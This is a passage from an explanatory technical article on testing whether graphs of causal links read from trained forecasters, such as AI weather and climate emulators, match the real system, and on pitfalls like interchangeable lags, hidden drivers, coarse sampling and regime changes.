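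Comparing the model with stimulation in the same individuals would remove one of these problems. *Toward Optimizing Thalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Cortical Modulation* (2026) extends NPI to 442 small volumes of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and 360 regions of the cortex. It checks the resulting maps against infrared stimulation in two macaques and reports agreement with known structure. Stimulating one part of the thalamus in two animals can test only a small part of such a map.

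### Weather models

Weather forecasters offer a different kind of check, because physics says how a disturbance should spread. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather, a set of four neural networks that take the state of the global atmosphere and predict it 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours later. They started from the average atmosphere for a season, x̄, and ran

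x(t+1) = N( x(t) ) − [ N(x̄) − x̄ ] + f

where N is the network and f is an optional steady push. The part in square brackets is the change that the network would make to the average atmosphere in one step. Subtracting it keeps that atmosphere still, so anything that moves comes from the disturbance.

In all four experiments, the disturbances spread outwards at realistic speeds. Nothing in the network's training forces a local change to have local effects, and Hakim and Masanam had expected an immediate worldwide response.

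- Heating the tropical atmosphere by 0.1 °C a day produced the expected winds near the heating, then a chain of waves that reached the middle latitudes over 20 days.
- A trough of low pressure over the western Pacific grew into a series of realistic winter storms.
- A dip of 100 metres in the height of one pressure surface, with the winds left unchanged, drew air inwards at about 5 metres per second after one hour. By six hours the wind had turned to blow around the low, as the Earth's rotation requires.
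- Weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic failed to grow, but those deeper than about 5 hectopascals became hurricanes. When the researchers removed all moisture from the air, a strong one died out.

The hurricane result is a real example of a threshold that small perturbations miss, because changing the pressure by a fraction of a hectopascal would not have produced a hurricane.

These experiments are good evidence that Pangu-Weather learned more than a catalogue of weather patterns, but Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier studies, not with a physics-based model's response to the same disturbances. They describe the agreement as qualitative. They also fed forecasts back as inputs, so the responses include mediated effects. In one case they found jumps every 3, 6 and 24 hours, where the run switched between networks. An analyst reading lags from such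 a run could mistake a switch for a delayed influence.

In physics-based weather models, tiny disturbances grow rapidly, and the smaller they are, the faster they grow at first. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather. Later tests found that Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network fails to reproduce it. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) reports that the model strongly damps random disturbances in its first step, perhaps because its compressed internal representation filters them out.

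Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* why trained networks can lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small initial differences. They used a version of Lorenz-96 with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, whose equations they knew. They trained 12 networks with the same design and training objective, changing only how much of the system's data each one was given. Networks given only the slow variables, at wide time intervals, had no butterfly effect. Networks given every variable at every step showed rapid growth much like the real system's.

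This comparison shows whether a mismatch comes from the probe or the network. The same probe detected rapid growth in the network that had learned it, so the other networks, where it detected none, had not learned it. The networks with less data also forecast the slow variables better, with errors about seven times smaller. Without the fast variables, small errors can no longer grow through them, but the network still learns the fast variables' average effect.

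Pangu-Weather follows the same pattern. As its time step shrinks from 24 hours to 1, it responds to small disturbances more like a physics-based model, but its forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the 1-hour network has the real butterfly effect, because it produces too much variation at the smallest scales. Also, early growth in physics-based models is fastest where it rains, which isn't always true in this network. Still, the most accurate forecaster in this family responds least like the atmosphere, so forecast accuracy is a poor guide to how realistically a model responds.

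The researchers also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. These backward networks had useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the forward version. Probing a backward network would give arrows from later weather to earlier weather. The direction of a lagged arrow comes from how the researchers arranged the inputs and outputs, and the network's skill doesn't confirm that direction.

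Some newer models add random variation to produce many forecasts from one starting state. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with a physics-based system. At scales of thousands of kilometres, differences between forecasts grew realistically. At about 400 kilometres, the model NeuralGCM-ENS started with less than a tenth of the expected spread and stayed below the expected level. The other three already had the full spread at that scale in their first forecast, so their growth there could not be tested. All the runs began on a single day in June 2021.

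Most of these tests measure how a disturbance spreads in space. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) comes closer to testing arrows between variables. It replaced one variable, such as temperature, wind or pressure, with its true values partway through a 60-day forecast and checked whether forecasts of the other variables improved. Two general-purpose models, Aurora and Prithvi WxC, carried the correction over to the other variables sensibly, even in the tropics, where meteorologists had long expected this to fail. GraphCast did worst, and in one setting it became unstable until the researchers changed which part of the atmosphere they corrected.

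In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) found that GraphCast also relies on an internal feature with no counterpart in the weather. The feature is tied to the mesh of points on which the model does its calculations, and removing it made the model's global pressure forecasts worse. A correct description of the model therefore has to include this feature, although no comparison with the atmosphere could confirm it.

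### The same perturbation in model and simulator

The most direct check is to make the same change in the trained model and in a trusted simulator. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) sets out such a test for cyclones. It finds the disturbance that grows fastest in the AI model FuXi, then puts it into WRF, a physics-based model, to see whether it grows there too.

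Climate researchers have done this on a larger scale with ACE, a family of neural networks that imitate climate simulators. They warm or cool one patch of the simulated ocean at a time and record the change in the Earth's energy balance, which is the sunlight absorbed minus the energy sent back to space. The resulting map shows how strongly each part of the ocean affects this one global quantity, much like one column of an influence tensor with the lags averaged out.

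Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, perturbed 109 patches of sea surface temperature in three versions of ACE. Two versions gave maps of the response broadly like the average of five physics-based models, while the third gave a noisy pattern that resembled the layout of the patches. They then used each map to estimate how the energy balance had changed since 1870. The version trained on historical weather had a plausible map but missed the expected downward trend. The noisy map gave a history comparable to those of the physics-based models, but Van Loon and colleagues suspect this is because its errors cancel.

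They couldn't tell which of the differences were errors, because the five physics-based models disagree with one another and nobody knows the true map. Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, solved this problem by training a new version, ACE2, on 51 simulated years from the climate model EAMv3, then changing the same 109 patches by up to 2 °C in both. Because EAMv3 had produced all of ACE2's training data, its responses were the correct answer.

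The two maps had a correlation of 0.53. They shared the same broad pattern, in which warming the western tropical Pacific makes the Earth lose more energy and warming the cooler subtropical waters makes it lose less. They differed most in the eastern Pacific just north of the equator.

Some disagreement is unavoidable, because the simulated weather varies from year to year. A full patch warms the ocean as a whole by only about 0.016 °C, and the energy balance naturally varies by about 0.2 watts per square metre between years. With ten years each for the warm and the cold run, the uncertainty in a patch's effect is

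0.2 × √(2/10) / (2 × 0.016) ≈ 3 watts per square metre per °C

If the true effects varied between patches with a standard deviation of 6 in the same units, this noise would limit the correlation to 0.8 even for a perfect copy. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues found many patches, mostly in the tropics, where the difference was larger than noise could produce.

The energy balance is also hard to predict. Each patch causes large gains in some regions and large losses in others, and the global effect is only a few percent of the regional peaks. ACE2 reproduced the regional patterns well for the three patches that Wu and colleagues examined closely, so a model can have good regional responses and still get a modest score on the global map.

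They suspect that ACE2's training data contained too few different patterns of ocean temperature. In 51 years of history, neighbouring parts of the ocean mostly warm and cool together, so the data contains few examples of one patch changing alone. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) compared several AI climate models and found something similar. The models reproduced the historical climate as well as a conventional model did, but their predictions diverged under conditions outside the training data.

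Training ACE2 on the patch experiments themselves would test this explanation. Wu and colleagues point out that this could require as many years of simulation as computing the map directly, which would cancel the benefit of ACE2 running about 100 times faster than the simulator.

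## When the model's graph differs from the system's

A probe can describe a forecaster correctly and still produce a graph that is wrong about the system. The earlier forecaster that split its weight between two neighbouring lags lost almost no accuracy, and a forecaster that uses only the wrong lag may lose little more. Suppose an instrument records a river's level x every few minutes, so that successive readings have a correlation of 0.99, and another quantity follows

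y(t) = 0.8 x(t−2) + noise

where x and the noise both have variance 1. These three forecasters have nearly the same error but different graphs:

| Forecaster of y(t) | Mean squared error | Arrows from x to y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 x(t−2) | 1.000 | lag 2 |
| 0.4 x(t−1) + 0.4 x(t−2) | 1.003 | lags 1 and 2 |
| 0.79 x(t−1) | 1.013 | lag 1 |

On a test set of 1,000 points, a mean squared error of 1 typically varies by about 0.045 by chance, more than three times the largest difference in the table. Checking the accuracy of one of these forecasters would therefore give no reason to suspect that its lag differs from the system's.

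### How much better the right lag has to be

In *When Does Forecasting Reveal Temporal Structure?*, Qian and Qian ask when forecast errors can identify the true lag. They separate recoverability (whether the record contains enough information to identify the lag) from the forecast margin, which is the extra error of the best forecaster that uses a wrong lag. They use the term structural stability for whether this margin is large enough to remain detectable despite imperfect training and a limited test set.

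Their simplest system has one input u with an unknown delay d:

y(t) = α u(t−d) + noise

If α is known and there are two possible delays, the best possible test picks the wrong one with probability

P(wrong) = Φ( −√(nΔ) / (2σ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n the number of time points, σ² the noise variance and Δ the forecast margin. Let α be 0.5, let u and the noise have variance 1, and let the values of u at the two delays have a correlation of 0.98. The margin is then 0.25 × 2 × (1 − 0.98) = 0.01, or 1% of the error. With 1,000 time points, the best test is wrong about 6% of the time. With 10,000, it is wrong about three times in ten million. A long record can therefore settle a lag that hardly matters for forecasting.

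In practice nobody knows α, and a forecaster with the wrong delay can adjust its other coefficients to compensate. Qian and Qian study this in a system where y also depends on its own past:

y(t) = a y(t−1) + b u(t−d) + noise

After the best possible adjustment, the margin is

Δ = b² × V × (1 − r²)

V is the variance of u at the true delay that y(t−1) does not explain. r is the partial correlation between u at the true delay and u at the wrong one, after removing what y(t−1) explains of each. If the effect b is 0.5, V is 1 and r is 0.98, then b²V(1 − r²) = 0.25 × 0.0396 = 0.0099. With a noise variance of 1, the wrong delay raises the mean squared error by about 1%.

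The target's own past can also compensate for a missing lag. In one of Qian and Qian's settings, replacing the true lag with its neighbour worsened the forecast by 0.069 when the neighbour was the only substitute, but by 0.046 when the model could also adjust its use of y(t−1).

Their main theorem says when the measured errors must put the true lag first. Let τ be the largest difference, over all the candidate lags, between a candidate's measured error and the error it would have with perfect fitting and unlimited test data. If

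Δ > 2τ

for the closest wrong lag, the true lag has the lowest measured error. The proof is short. Bad luck and poor training can make the true lag look worse by at most τ and a wrong lag look better by at most τ, so together they can close a gap of at most 2τ. The stability ratio is Δ/(2τ), and a ratio above 1 guarantees the right choice. In the example with a margin of 0.0099, τ would have to be below 0.005.

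This condition is hard to meet, partly because τ includes errors that all the candidates share. An unusually noisy test period raises every candidate's error together, which increases τ but leaves the ranking the same. Comparing two lags' squared errors point by point removes most of the shared noise. With well-fitted models, about 1,600 test points are then enough to put a margin of 0.0099 two standard errors above zero. An analyst with real data also can't calculate the ratio, because computing τ requires the ideal errors, which are known only in simulations.

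Qian and Qian trained small neural networks and least-squares regressions on short simulated records from the system that depends on its own past. They fitted a separate model for each candidate lag and chose the lag whose model had the lowest error on fresh data.

| | Neural networks | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Selections | 5,184 | 5,184 |
| Wrong selections | 38.46% | 37.50% |
| Selections with a ratio above 1 | 84 | 96 |
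| Wrong selections with a ratio above 1 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem guarantees the zeros, so they confirm the calculations but don't show that the ratio is useful. Fewer than 2% of the selections met the condition, while more than 60% were right. The ratio predicted individual mistakes only weakly (correlation −0.20), though better than the margin alone (−0.08).

The numbers of models and selections imply that each choice was between two lags. Guessing would then be wrong half the time, so the error rates are high. But the data were scarce, with as few as 16 points for training and 8 for selection. In a milder test with more data, 99.74% of selections were right. The two kinds of model gave similar results, which suggests that the difficulty came from the data rather than from using neural networks. In another experiment, on the simpler system, 9.95% of selections failed only because the selection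 set was too small to show that the right model was better. In 2.82%, the trained models themselves were in the wrong order. More test data may therefore help more than longer training.

None of this tests a clamped graph. Qian and Qian allow each model one candidate lag of the input and compare the models' errors, whereas a trained forecaster takes all the lags as inputs and can divide its weight among them. The margin formula is still useful for probing a forecaster because it needs only estimates of b, V and r. If replacing lag 2 with lag 1 would raise the error by 1%, and the forecaster's error may be 2% above the best achievable, its accuracy is no evidence for either lag, and it would be better to report "lag 1 or 2".

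### Equally accurate models with different graphs

Whole variables can also substitute for one another, so models with similar error can use different variables. Statisticians call the set of models whose error is close to the best a Rashomon set. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposed measuring a variable's importance across this set, and *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) developed the idea further.

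In the river example, the coefficient on x(t−1) ranges from −0.71 to 0.71 among linear forecasters whose error is within 1% of the best, although its true value is zero. The sum of the coefficients on x(t−1) and x(t−2) ranges only from 0.70 to 0.90. The data therefore establish that y depends on x, but not at which lag. An analyst could show this with an arrow labelled "lag 1 or 2", but could not tell from a single model that the label was needed.

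Trained models differ in this way in practice. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examined the ten best models on each of 81 datasets. In one case, a feature ranked first of 20 for one model and eleventh for another, although the two models were almost equally accurate.

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for time series in *Same Error, Different Function*. They trained four kinds of network to forecast the next day's volatility of S&P 500 stocks from the previous 100 days. They combined each kind with three optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, and trained each of the 12 combinations 13 times. For 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations, there was no statistically significant difference in error. But SHAP scores showed that recurrent networks trained with Adam relied mainly on recent days, while those trained with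 Muon also drew on a band of days in the middle of the window.

Random starting weights don't explain such differences. Cortesi and colleagues also trained networks from identical starting weights, on the same data in the same order, and changed only the optimizer. In 11 of 12 comparisons, forecasts from different optimizers were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as forecasts from repeated runs with one optimizer. An analyst who repeats training with new seeds but always uses Adam would miss the differences caused by the choice of optimizer.

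A simple linear model built on averages of past volatility had a lower error (0.567) than any of the networks (0.575 or more). The middle band in the Muon networks therefore did not visibly improve accuracy, and it would be rash to interpret it as a delay in the stock market.

In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found that models with similar validation error can make different forecasts. They trained 19 kinds of network on 11 datasets and kept every model within 5% of the best validation error. In one forecast of electricity demand in Queensland, 165 of the 332 models they kept predicted the peak for the same evening, and the other 167 predicted it for the following morning. They didn't compare which inputs the models used, so the models' graphs may have the same arrows with different strengths.

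### A diagnostic to run before training

Some of these problems are visible in the inputs alone. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, propose a check for interactions, where the level of one variable changes the effect of another. They extend NAVAR, the network used for the democracy data, by multiplying each variable's contribution by "gates" that depend on other variables:

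contribution of j = f( past of j ) × g( past of k ) × …

If two candidate variables k and m are always equal, gates of e^(0.5k) and e^(0.1m) have the same product as gates of e^(0.1k) and e^(0.5m), so no amount of data can show which variable matters more.

The check is the effective rank of the inputs:

r_eff = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of all the lagged candidate inputs. It estimates how many independent directions the inputs cover. For two standardised inputs with correlation ρ, it equals 2/(1 + ρ²). That is 2 for unrelated inputs, 1.6 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.01 for the two river readings, which are in effect one input.

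A high rank doesn't guarantee a reliable result, so Kuskova and colleagues also train the model twice with different seeds and check whether the same interaction ranks first both times. The outcome was different for each of three datasets.

In air-quality data from Beijing, the effective rank was above 4 at all four sites. Temperature came out at every site as the variable that most changes the effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone, which is consistent with atmospheric chemistry. In World Bank development data the rank was also high, though the paper gives it as "4.47 of 4", which is impossible by its own definition. The variable that most changes the effect of resource income on growth was investment in one run and trade openness in the other. In volatility data for eight stock indices, which move closely together, the rank was below 2 and two runs agreed only 44% of the time, yet in each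 run the top index scored 1.9 to 5.8 times as high as the runner-up. A wide lead in one trained model is therefore poor evidence that a second model would put the same variable first.

The case for the diagnostic is weaker than these examples suggest. A second test in Beijing, on how wind changes the link between fine and coarse particles, had an effective rank of about 3 or less. Kuskova and colleagues count it as a failed recovery because wind never came first. But dew point came first at three of the four sites, and they offer a plausible physical reason, so the textbook expectation may have been wrong. Effective rank also grows with the number of inputs, so no single cutoff suits every dataset, and it detects only linear overlap. If x is symmetric around zero, x and x² are uncorrelated and have an effective rank of 2, the maximum for two inputs, although x determines x².

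The study concerns interactions rather than simple directed edges, but the effective rank is just as easy to compute for the lags and variables of an ordinary forecaster. A low effective rank is a good reason to group inputs before drawing a graph.

### Hidden causes

More data can eventually separate inputs that are merely similar. It can't correct for a cause that nobody recorded. With the two river gauges, rain makes up half of each gauge's variance, and gauge A's last reading explains a quarter of the variance of gauge B. In general, if a hidden driver without memory reaches A one step before B and makes up shares s_A and s_B of their variances, A explains a share

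R² = s_A × s_B

of B's variance. An arrow that explains 4% therefore needs a hidden driver responsible for only 20% of each series. Anyone who knows the system can judge whether such a driver is plausible.

Alexandre and Finc (2026), in *Directed Brain–Body Graphs Across Timescales*, automate this kind of reasoning for recordings of the brain, heart and breathing. They remove an arrow's fitted contribution from the target, then add a simulated driver that reaches the source first and the target later, and strengthen it until the arrow returns at its original size. They test 20 kinds of driver, and the arrow's robustness value is the lowest strength that restores it, expressed as a share of variance. This value is an upper limit on the strength needed, because a kind of driver they didn't test might need less.

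In simulations with known structure, the robustness value separated real from false arrows with an AUROC of 0.80. Arrow size had an AUROC of 0.40, worse than guessing. False arrows tended to be larger than real ones, so a minimum-size cutoff would not have removed them.

In real recordings, Alexandre and Finc looked at arrows between brain and heart that appeared whether or not the model included breathing. A hidden driver no stronger than breathing could have produced 49% of these arrows in sleep, and 94% and 79% in two sets of recordings from people who were awake. This doesn't show that the arrows are false. Their method fits regressions directly to the data, but the same problem would arise with a forecaster trained on the same signals.

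### Effects within a step and coarse sampling

If an effect takes less than one time step, a forecaster that uses only past values can find the right source with the wrong delay. Suppose

x(t) = 0.9 x(t−1) + noise

y(t) = 0.8 x(t) + noise

The best forecast of y from the past is 0.72 x(t−1), so the graph shows an arrow at lag 1 even though x affects y without delay. If the values of x were independent over time, its past would not help predict y(t), and the arrow would disappear. So whether the graph shows the effect depends on how x depends on its own past, even when its effect on y stays the same.

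Coarse sampling can hide an intermediate variable even when that variable is recorded. Suppose x affects y one minute later and y affects z one minute after that, with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6, and no series depends on its own past. With readings every minute, the graph correctly runs from x to y to z. With readings every two minutes, z depends on the previous reading of x, with a coefficient of 0.48. The value of y that affects z falls between two readings, and the recorded values of y are unrelated to those of x and z. The graph therefore has a direct arrow from x to z and leaves y unconnected.

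Putting fast and slow series on a common time grid causes further errors. If a sensor reports at 12:00 and 13:00 and the analyst fills the gap with a straight line, the value at 12:30 is the average of the two readings. A forecaster given that value at 12:30 is using information from 13:00. Alexandre and Finc tested this on 64 simulated recordings in which breathing affects heart rate but not the reverse. A standard regression on common grids produced a reversed arrow, from heart rate to breathing, in all 64. Their own method, which uses each signal's samples at their original times, produced it in 4%. When they interpolated every signal to 50 readings a second, the reversed arrow returned in every recording.

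### Changing regimes

A change in the system can hide a real arrow or create a false one. If x raises y by 0.8 during the first half of a record and lowers it by 0.8 during the second, a linear forecaster trained on the whole record learns a coefficient of zero.

False arrows arise when unrelated series shift together. Suppose two series are pure noise with variance 1, and a policy change halfway through the record raises both means by 2. Over the whole record, a high value in one series then predicts a high next value in the other. The best linear forecast of either series from the last values of both has a coefficient of 1/3 on each value, so the graph has arrows in both directions. Within either half, all the coefficients are zero.

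Training a separate model on each regime avoids both errors, but each model has a smaller sample, so some arrows will differ by chance. *BACE* (2025), a method for brain recordings, handles this by resampling the trials from each behavioural context 1,000 times. It treats an arrow as different between two contexts only if the interval for the difference excludes zero and the difference remains significant after correction for multiple tests.

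### Checks on the graph

The first check is to retrain the forecaster with several random seeds and report how often each arrow appears. Coppedge and colleagues did this with five seeds for their graph of democracy and its institutions, and got graphs with between 59 and 84 arrows. Across the five runs, 49 arrows appeared every time, 71 at least three times, and 92 at least once. The graph in their main text was the largest, and 35 of its 84 arrows were missing from at least one other run.

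Five runs are a minimum. An arrow that appears in only 55% of all possible runs still has a 5% chance of appearing in all five. To have the same chance of appearing in all of 20 runs, it would have to appear in 86% of possible runs, so 20 out of 20 is much stronger evidence that the arrow appears consistently.

Changing the optimizer and the type of network also helps, as the volatility forecasts show, and so does training on different parts of the data. *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models* (2020) found that good predictions from recordings of monkeys' visual cortex did not ensure a correct interpretation, and it recommends comparing models across data samples to separate true features from noise. An arrow that appears in only some of the models is doubtful as a claim about the system, but even one that appears in all of them may be false, like the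 arrow between the two gauges.

**Changing the window and the probe.** A graph that depends on the length of the input window is suspect. Adedayo (2026), in *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery*, turns this into a measure:

D(p) = share of possible arrows that change when the history grows from p − 1 to p steps

The lag under test stays fixed at one step, and the extra history is used only to rule out false arrows. If the recorded variables capture the state of the system, D should fall to about zero once the history is long enough. In simulations with ten series, the graph was stable in every run when nothing was hidden. When a hidden driver with memory acted on the series, one method's graph changed in all ten runs and a stricter method's graph changed in eight.

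This works because each past reading adds a little information about a driver that persists, so it fails when the driver has no memory. In the gauge example, only A's last reading contains the rain that is about to reach B, so older readings change nothing and the false arrow passes the test. An unstable graph doesn't identify the cause either, since missing lags, coarse sampling and changing regimes have the same effect. Adedayo also found that connections in recordings of neurons dropped when the history grew from one step to two. But the drop wasn't statistically significant, because equally large changes appeared too often in simulated data without hidden memory.

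One check is to retrain the forecaster with windows of, say, 5, 10 and 20 steps and compare the arrows at the lags all three cover. Arrows that pile up at the longest lag suggest the window is too short. The analyst should then repeat the probe with other clamp sizes and times. Wang and colleagues describe another check that needs no retraining. They rank each target's possible inputs separately in every window, then look at the average and spread of each input's ranks. In their simulations, real arrows ranked higher and more consistently than false ones.

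Algorithms such as PCMCI+ estimate the data graph directly from the data, without the forecaster. If an arrow appears only in the model graph, it may be a quirk of training or a nonlinear effect that the algorithm missed. If it appears only in the algorithm's graph, the forecaster may have found a substitute for that input. Agreement between the graphs is weaker evidence than it seems, because both come from the same record and share its gaps. For example, PCMCI+ would also connect the two gauges. A method that allows for hidden causes, such as LPCMCI, can instead mark that arrow as possibly due to a common cause.

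To measure how much such gaps matter, the analyst can simulate data that resemble the real series, delete one common cause from it, and run both methods on the rest. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for methods of this kind, creates hidden causes in the same way. It also includes effects that cancel each other out and effects too weak to detect easily.

Where it is safe to change the system, an experiment is the strongest check on the model's graph. Suppose the graph of a water network shows that raising a pump's speed by one unit raises the pressure elsewhere by 0.5 two minutes later. The operator picks 200 well-separated moments and tosses a coin at each to decide whether to raise the speed by one unit. If the pressure has a noise variance of 1 after subtracting a forecast made before the toss, the difference between the two groups of about 100 has a standard error of 0.14, so a real effect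 of 0.5 would be easy to detect. Because the coin decides when the speed changes, water demand or any other hidden driver can't systematically coincide with the changes.

Past events are a weaker substitute for an experiment. If the pump once stopped for maintenance, the record shows what happened to the pressure afterwards, but the operators may have chosen a quiet night when demand was already falling, which could also have affected the pressure.
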